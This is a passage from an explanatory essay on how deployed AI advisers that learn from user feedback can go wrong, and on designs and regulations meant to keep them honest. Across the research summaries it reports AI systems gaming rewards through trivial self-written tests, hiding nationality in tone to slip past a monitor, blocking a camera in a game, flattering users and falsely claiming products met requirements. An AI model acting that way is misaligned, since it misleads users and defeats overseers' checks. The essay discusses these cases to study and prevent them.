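The adviser can learn what a recommendation does only if some patients receive it. The clinic could draw up three options that its doctors consider acceptable for a given kind of patient: wait a week and watch for certain symptoms, phone the nurse tomorrow, or see a doctor today. In 5% of cases, the adviser would pick one at random, and a month later someone who doesn't know which it picked would ask how the patient is. Over time, the adviser can learn which option works best for whom. Because the doctors accept all three options, the random choice doesn't give any patient advice they would object to.

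Learning is also slow here. With 500 such cases in 10,000, each option gets about 167. If roughly half of the patients recover within the month, the clinic could detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between two options but would probably miss one of 5 points.

Because patients now read the advice, the adviser can once again gain by changing them. The danger depends on what the clinic records. If it records how patients feel after two weeks, the most soothing option will tend to win. If it records only what patients say by phone, an option that drives dissatisfied patients to another clinic may look good because those patients don't answer. Software that chooses separately for each patient could also learn who is easily reassured, just as the simulated therapist learned whom it could exploit. The software can't invent new wording, which helps protect patients. The clinic can protect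 them further by recording outcomes that reassurance doesn't change, such as emergency admissions or hospital diagnoses, and by asking, for each option, what would happen if every patient got it.

### Holdout patients as training data

Medical statisticians reached a similar design, in which a holdout can supply the data for the next version of a risk score as well as measure whether advice helps. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies how large the holdout should be. Its example is ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin cuts the risk by about a third but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women at high risk.

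Refitting ASPRE to all recent patients would cause the same problem as retraining the clinic's preventive score, because aspirin makes the women ASPRE flagged look safe. In the journal version of the paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use deliberately exaggerated numbers to show that this can be worse than having no score. In their example, a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin. After the refit, their risk is perhaps 70%, because doctors who would have prescribed aspirin on their own judgement are falsely reassured by the new score.

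With a holdout, a random set of women get no score and receive ordinary care, and the developer fits the new version to their records alone. Let $n$ be the size of the holdout and $N$ the total number of women. Let $k_1$ be the expected harm per woman without a score and $k_2(n)$ the harm per woman with a score fitted to $n$ cases. The total harm is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N - n)$$

A larger holdout leaves more women without a score but makes the score better for everyone else. If the harm with a score falls towards a floor $k$ as $k + c/n$, then for large $N$ the total is lowest near

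$$n = \sqrt{\frac{cN}{k_1 - k}}$$

A population 100 times as large therefore needs a holdout only 10 times as large, so the share of people who don't get the advice is one tenth as large.

For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version every five years, $N$ is 400,000. The best holdout was estimated at 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with data, gave 13,313. The choice of method hardly matters, since the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years was 8,172 with the first and 8,164 with the second. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large. They did not have the original patient data, so they combined published rates with a learning curve from synthetic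 records. The figure of about 10,000 is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

They also proved that the total excess harm grows only like $N^{2/3}$ if the developer times the updates well. The harm grows in proportion to $N$ if the developer never updates the score, or if the developer refits it to patients whose care it influenced. The proof assumes that the risks drift continuously and that a more accurate score leads to proportionately better care.

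The method also assumes that women in the holdout get the care they would have had if no score existed. But, as with repeated questions, a doctor who has used the score for years may have learned roughly what it would return. Giving holdout patients to separate doctors would help, provided those doctors have not picked up the same habits. Withholding the score from some patients also raises an ethical problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing a holdout can be the worse choice, since everyone then gets an inaccurate score, though they accept that a holdout is ruled out where going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient. They find a holdout easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which dentists usually catch anyway.

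### Questions that have already been settled

A developer can avoid withholding any answers by training the adviser on events that were over before it commented on them. Public forecasting questions, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates by a given date, are a convenient source. The model gets the question and news from before that date, states a probability, and earns more reward the smaller its squared error. Because the model cannot have influenced the result, the reward favours its honest estimate, as it does for an erased answer.

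A single question gives very little evidence about which forecast is better. If the true chance of an event is 60%, a forecast of 60% has an average squared error only 0.01 lower than a forecast of 70%, but on any one question their errors differ by 0.07 or 0.13, depending on whether the event happens. It takes around 400 such questions to show clearly that the 60% forecast is better.

The questions must also have resolved after the model's training data ends, and any news articles in the prompt must date from before the answer was public. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it already knows is not enough, so a developer who rewards answers to older questions may be rewarding memory. The supply of usable questions is limited, although it grows every day.

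*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a whole system on this principle. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after its release may affect its training or the choice between versions of it. Most text appears in the data as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say without learning to imitate it. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a future version.

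The earlier version's advice may have affected those outcomes, as advice affected the records of patients denied the oxygen machine. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by treating a published prediction as one of the causes of what followed, so that the predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. If several predictions would each make themselves true, separate code must still choose which outcome to favour, but it does so by written criteria that people can audit.

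The paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors combine to cause serious harm. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a million predictors were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times as common, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that the real values are small but measures neither. It specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes, which are the referral adviser's main problem.

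Training an adviser on settled questions has the same limit as training it on erased answers, because both reward forecasts and not recommendations. Settled questions also cover only events that someone thought worth recording in public. A model could learn to state sensible probabilities from thousands of elections and interest-rate decisions, and still have no data showing that 35 in 100 of the clinic's patients given a 22% risk are now ill.

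## Limiting what feedback can change, and checking each change

Suppose the clinic has now phoned 100 patients with the new infection's symptoms, each of whom the adviser had given a 22% chance of serious illness, and learned that 35 were seriously ill. Someone must decide what this finding can change: nothing until the clinic next replaces the adviser, only the stated probabilities, the notes and instructions around the model, or the model's weights. Letting feedback change more of the system allows it to correct more kinds of error, but also gives training more ways to raise the score by influencing patients instead of helping them.

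### Changing nothing

The clinic can freeze the adviser and replace it every year or so. An auditor who tests it in March is then testing the same system that patients use in October, and anyone investigating a bad recommendation can reproduce the error. The adviser can't learn which patients like soothing words, and outsiders can't manipulate it by rating its answers. A frozen chatbot may still give in to a user who argues, but unless it has a memory, this won't affect the next conversation.

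The drawback is that the adviser can drift between replacements. Under the clinic's weights, sending home 1,000 patients with the new infection does as much harm as about 71 extra missed illnesses. If 1,000 such patients come each year, and the infection arrives at a random time between annual replacements, it will be six months on average before a new version can take account of it. In that time 500 of these patients will come, and sending them home does as much harm as about 36 missed illnesses. Replacing the adviser every three months would reduce that harm to about 9 missed illnesses, but the clinic would have to pay for four rounds of testing a year.

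If the developer chose the successor by its thumbs-up ratings, users' reactions could still change the advice. The developer therefore has to choose it using diagnoses or other evidence that soothing words can't improve.

### Changing two numbers

A much smaller change than retraining is to leave the adviser alone and correct its probabilities on the way out:

$$p' = \sigma(a \cdot \text{logit}\,p + b)$$

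Here $p$ is the adviser's estimate and $p'$ is the one the doctor sees. The logit of $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. Changing $b$ moves every estimate up or down. The estimates become less extreme when $a$ is below 1 and more extreme when it is above 1.

To refit the referral adviser, suppose the clinic follows up 200 patients given 20% and 200 given 80%, whether or not they went to hospital. It finds 20 ill in the lower group (10%) and 100 in the higher one (50%). The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.386 and 1.386, and those of 10% and 50% are −2.197 and 0, so

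$$-1.386a + b = -2.197 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.386a + b = 0$$

The solution is $a = 0.79$ and $b = -1.10$. With more than two groups, usually no pair of numbers matches them all, so the software picks the pair that makes the observed diagnoses most probable.

| Adviser's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 80% | 50% |

The clinic now refers patients whose original estimate was at least 58%. The clinic needed only 400 follow-ups because the software had just two numbers to estimate. The corrected estimate of 25%, for example, has a standard error of under 3 percentage points if the formula has roughly the right shape.

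Such a small update gives the adviser little room to learn persuasion. It doesn't change the wording or, as long as $a$ is positive, the order of the patients. Two patients with the same estimate always get the same correction, so the update cannot single out gullible patients the way the simulated therapist did when only 2% of its users were exploitable. If the clinic allows $a$ to range from 0.5 to 1.5 and $b$ from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.01, there are about 40,000 possible settings, or about 15 bits of information, whereas a language model has billions of weights.

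Two numbers can still do harm if the clinic fits them to the wrong signal. Patients presumably prefer to hear a low risk, so fitting $b$ to their ratings would lower it. Lowering $b$ by 1 turns every 40% risk into 20%, without the model having to identify which patients are gullible. Fitting to outcomes can also do harm. For the preventive score, where treatment halves the risk, fitting to the raw outcomes would lower a correct 40% to 20%, and doctors would stop the treatment. The clinic would need to fit that score to outcomes from patients whose doctors did not see it.

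The correction also can't help with the infection. Suppose 1,000 patients get an estimate of 22%, and 200 of them have the infection's symptoms. If 35% of those 200 and 22% of the rest are ill, the group's rate is 24.6%. Refitting would raise everyone's estimate to about that figure, and all 1,000 would still go home. If 700 had the symptoms, the group's rate would be 31%, and the clinic would send all 1,000 to hospital, including 300 who should have stayed at home.

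### Entries that somebody has read

To treat the infected patients differently, the adviser needs information about the infection. In a simple risk score, the clinic can add a rule that raises the logit by 0.65 for this combination of symptoms, which increases the estimated risk from 22% to 35%. In a chatbot, it can add a line to the standing instructions stating that 35 of 100 patients with these symptoms turned out to be seriously ill, along with the district and month. Software could draft these entries from the follow-up records, but a member of staff would have to check each one against the evidence before it took effect.

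Unlike a change to the weights, an entry in plain language is readable by anyone. It can also have an expiry date, and deleting it restores the previous adviser exactly. To remove one fact from the weights, a developer usually has to go back to an older version and lose everything learned since.

But a reviewer who can tell that an entry is true may still not foresee how it will affect the model's advice. "Patients here respond well to reassurance" could be accurate, yet it would push the model towards the wording that brings fewer ill patients back in time. So the clinic should accept entries about illnesses and outcomes, and reject entries about what patients like. It should also run the model on a fixed set of old cases with and without each new entry, to catch unintended effects such as a line about a rash changing the advice on back pain.

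Review of this kind works for a few entries a month that serve a whole clinic. Nobody could check the personal notes of hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and most users wouldn't want a stranger to read them. That leaves the user as the only reviewer, and a woman who believes that antibiotics cure her colds won't correct a note that says they do.

### New weights behind a release gate

Retraining the weights can correct almost any error, including errors that nobody could describe with a rule, but it can also teach the adviser almost anything else. The cautious way is to retrain in batches. The developer collects outcomes for, say, three months, trains a copy of the adviser on them, and tests the copy while patients keep using the old version. The copy replaces the old version only if it passes a release gate, a set of checks with pass marks fixed in advance.

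Testing a new version is useful only if the test measures something different from what the training rewarded. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed an A/B test that measured much the same kind of approval the model had been trained on. Cursor also tests each version before release, but it had to fix both of Composer's tricks after they appeared. The clinic should therefore keep the outcomes of some followed-up patients out of training and use them to judge every candidate version.

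The more candidate versions a developer tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If a candidate that is no better than the old version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries 20 such candidates has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Small losses also add up. A rule that lets each version miss 1 more ill patient in 100 than the previous one would allow 10 more in 100 after ten releases. Developers can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the first approved version as well as the current one.

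Even a good gate covers only a sample of the adviser's behavior, which is a reason to examine the reward as well. Several research groups have tried to design training that reduces an adviser's incentive to influence people.

### Ratings given in hindsight

A user who rates advice right after a conversation is rating how they expect things to turn out, and the adviser can make them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the rater the outcome first. Real outcomes take time, and exposing people to bad ones for the sake of training would be wrong, so a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences. The conversation does not affect the simulator's model of the world, so the adviser cannot gain by trying to distort it.

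They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. It could see the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the stated requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Spending $500 when a $400 product was suitable therefore scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and this score fell. In one example, none of the televisions on offer had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

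The team then had 200 people each use one of the two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B. They rated it after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
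| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Participants shopped for products the researchers had assigned, and the assistants' answers were written in advance, so the test shows the effect of misleading answers more than how people behave when spending their own money.

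The method depends on simulating outcomes accurately, which is easy when the outcome is a television's resolution. But a simulator trained before the new infection would show 22% of the clinic's patients falling ill, confirming the adviser's error. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot would not have been rated lower for talking someone out of a suitable product. The theory also assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. If the advice has changed what the user wants, as when Bob came to believe conspiracy theories, a rating given in hindsight still comes from the changed person. Liang and colleagues say that longer, many-stage processes will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

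### Rewarding one step at a time

Advice often runs over many messages, and an early one can prepare the ground for later ratings. Suppose the clinic's chatbot writes to a patient every week. In the first week it could tell her not to trust other sources. That message lowers her rating by 0.1, but it raises each of the next ten by 0.05 because she has stopped comparing the advice with anyone else's. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own:

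$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for this step and $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later steps count. With $\gamma = 1$, the isolating message gains 0.4 overall, so training encourages it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, drops the later terms. Each action earns only its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. A doctor who read the isolating message would presumably mark it down, and the ten better ratings would no longer count in its favour. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, because training optimises each step on its own and only the overseer considers later effects.

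In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code, earning reward when the code passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write valid but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. With the same rewards for each step, the MONA version earned less reward but wrote better code.

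In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training passed the information on through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant doubtfully. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationality made no difference to its performance. In a third, a simple grid game, programs that planned further ahead learned to block a camera to score twice, but a program that planned a single step did not.

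Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears on hindsight ratings. Instead of using the overseer's opinion, they had a frozen model finish the loan task and scored the rewriting step on the result. The rewriting model learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through its tone, and the cheating returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer and never on its results, and they contrast this with Liang and colleagues' approach.

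For an adviser this is a heavy restriction. The clinic's doctors would go on approving "stay at home" for patients at 22% until they heard about the infection. They could learn of it from the follow-up calls, as a finding about all such patients, without anyone scoring individual messages by their results. MONA also does nothing about sycophancy within a single reply, because "nothing to worry about" can earn approval at once. The system can still gain by fooling its overseer, and it can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. MONA's designers don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think the harm those systems can do is still limited.

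The choice between the two methods probably depends on the product. A chatbot that answers one question about a rash has little opportunity for long-term planning, and the main risk is that it will sound too hopeful, which hindsight ratings address. A companion app that talks to the same person every day can gain more by influencing them gradually, so training it on eventual outcomes is riskier.

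### Leaving one route out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a causal diagram to trace the routes by which an action can affect the score. Some routes run through a "delicate" state that the system should have no reason to control, such as a person's beliefs or mood. The method compares the action with a baseline action in a causal model and counts only the effects along approved routes, holding everything else at the value it would naturally have had. Changing the delicate state may still increase the reward in the environment, but the system is no longer trained on that part of the reward.

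The clinic's two wordings illustrate this. The list of warning signs got a thumbs-up from 70% of patients and the soothing message from 85%. Suppose that a bare "stay at home" would get 60%, and that a causal model divides the differences in approval as follows.

| Wording | Effect through useful information | Effect through the patient's worry | Full rating | Rating without the worry route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
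| Warning signs | +15 | −5 | 70% | 75% |
| Nothing to worry about | 0 | +25 | 85% | 60% |

With the worry route left out, the list of warning signs scores higher than the soothing message. That result depends on how the model splits the 25 points between useful information and relief from worry, and nobody can observe how a patient would have rated a soothing message without being soothed. If the model wrongly credited 20 of the 25 points to useful information, the soothing message would score 80%, again higher than the list. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because nobody reads its erased answers, whereas this method removes the worry route only inside a model.

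The method also removes the reward for changing the delicate state, but it doesn't prevent the change. Advice written to inform people can still frighten them. A clinic may also want its adviser to calm patients who are needlessly afraid, and an adviser whose reward leaves out worry gets no credit for doing so.

### What to record for each version

All of these designs can fail without anyone noticing, so the developer needs records that would reveal a failure. For each version, the log should list the signals that went into it, with the number and source of each. It should separate diagnoses from ratings, and outcomes of patients who saw the advice from outcomes of those who didn't. It should also include counts per account, because the damage from malicious ratings depended more on their number than on their share of the data.

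The log should also record everything that differs from the previous version, including the system prompt, the referral threshold, the memory software and the two correction numbers. A small change can have large effects, so a list of changes is not enough. Running both versions on the same few thousand stored cases shows which recommendations changed and for whom.

Tests on vulnerable users need specially chosen cases, because a random sample of conversations includes few such users. If an adviser behaves harmfully in 10% of its conversations with a vulnerable group, 50 test conversations with that group have a more than 99% chance of including at least one harmful one. The loan experiment suggests a way to build these cases. The tester keeps the medical facts the same, changes only a sign of vulnerability, such as a remark that the patient lives alone and trusts the chatbot completely,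 and checks whether the advice changes. The test will miss any clue that the adviser picks up but the testers didn't think of, like the favourite colours in the simulated therapy chats.

### Uptake without benefit

The last thing to record is the share of people who follow the advice, along with how much better the whole advised group does than a holdout group. Suppose 50% of patients recover without advice. With the current version, 60% of advised patients follow the advice and 53% of all advised patients recover. After an update, 75% follow it, but the recovery rate is still 53%. If advice helps only those who follow it, the gain per follower has dropped from 5 percentage points to 4. If the new followers had gained as much as the old ones, 53.75% would have recovered.

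Training can raise uptake by making advice more useful or more persuasive. If recoveries don't rise too, persuasion is the likelier explanation, because we would expect more useful advice to increase both. In the British trial, for example, flattery was associated with higher uptake. Extra uptake can also burden patients. If following the advice means taking a day off work, 15 more patients in every 100 now lose a day without benefit.

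A rise in uptake without a visible rise in benefit can also have innocent explanations. The additional patients who follow the advice may have minor complaints and would have recovered anyway, or the benefit may have risen too little to detect. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise in uptake from 60% to 75% takes about 150 patients per version, but detecting a rise in recovery from 53% to 53.75% takes about 70,000. A developer will therefore almost always see uptake move first. One such result is a reason to hold the release and examine what changed in the wording. If uptake climbs over several releases while the pooled benefit stays flat, there is a strong case for going back to an older version.

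### What regulators require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. This fits the survival model that kept patients off the oxygen machine and then learned from their deaths. It less clearly covers an adviser that soothes everyone equally and gets high ratings for it. It also isn't obvious whether an adviser "continues to learn" if it is frozen in use but its developer replaces it each year with a version trained on its records, although the feedback loop is the same.

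Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to the official online text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. The data may come from organisations that use the system, so a clinic could pass on its hospital letters. But the article doesn't explicitly require data on what happened to the people advised, or a comparison group. A provider could comply by tracking accuracy on the cases whose results happen to reach it.

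These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers only three months before the earlier date. Neither article covers advisers that the Act does not class as high-risk, which may include general chatbots that people ask about their health.

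The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has something close to a release gate for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead describe planned changes in its original application. FDA staff Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explain the plan's parts in a webinar of the same name, which covers the preceding version. The plan lists specific changes and states whether software or people will make them, and whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites. It sets out how the manufacturer will retrain the model, keep test data separate and decide whether the new version passes. It also assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together, which guards against small losses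 adding up.

Their example is a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan allows retraining for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that works 20% faster and is otherwise equivalent needs no new application, but using a different dose of the imaging drug requires one. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of that earlier version, adds that a manufacturer who departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

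These plans are optional, and the guidance isn't binding. It covers only medical devices, which excludes, for instance, an app that offers daily motivational tips. Manufacturers propose their own pass marks, and marks like those in the imaging example do not show whether patients fare better. The radiotherapy model whose AUC rose while more patients died would have passed a check based on AUC. These plans also suit a device with one narrow function better than a chatbot. In *FDA Perspective*, a talk on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) listed questions the agency still had to consider, including how specific a planned change to such a system can be, what limits automatic updates need, and how users should learn of them.

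Neither set of rules settles how to do the monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the difficulties, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society. Workshop participants said they lacked reliable answers to check outputs against, and according to the literature, such answers are often late, costly or missing. Participants also reported that pop-up surveys mostly reach unhappy people, and that organisations often have no plan for responding when monitoring finds something odd.

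The report sets no requirements and recommends no particular method. Rao and colleagues say research is thin on feedback loops between people and AI systems, and on how users change their behaviour in response to a system. They say it is also thin on measures of benefit to people, so a developer who wants to compare uptake with benefit has no agreed standard to follow.
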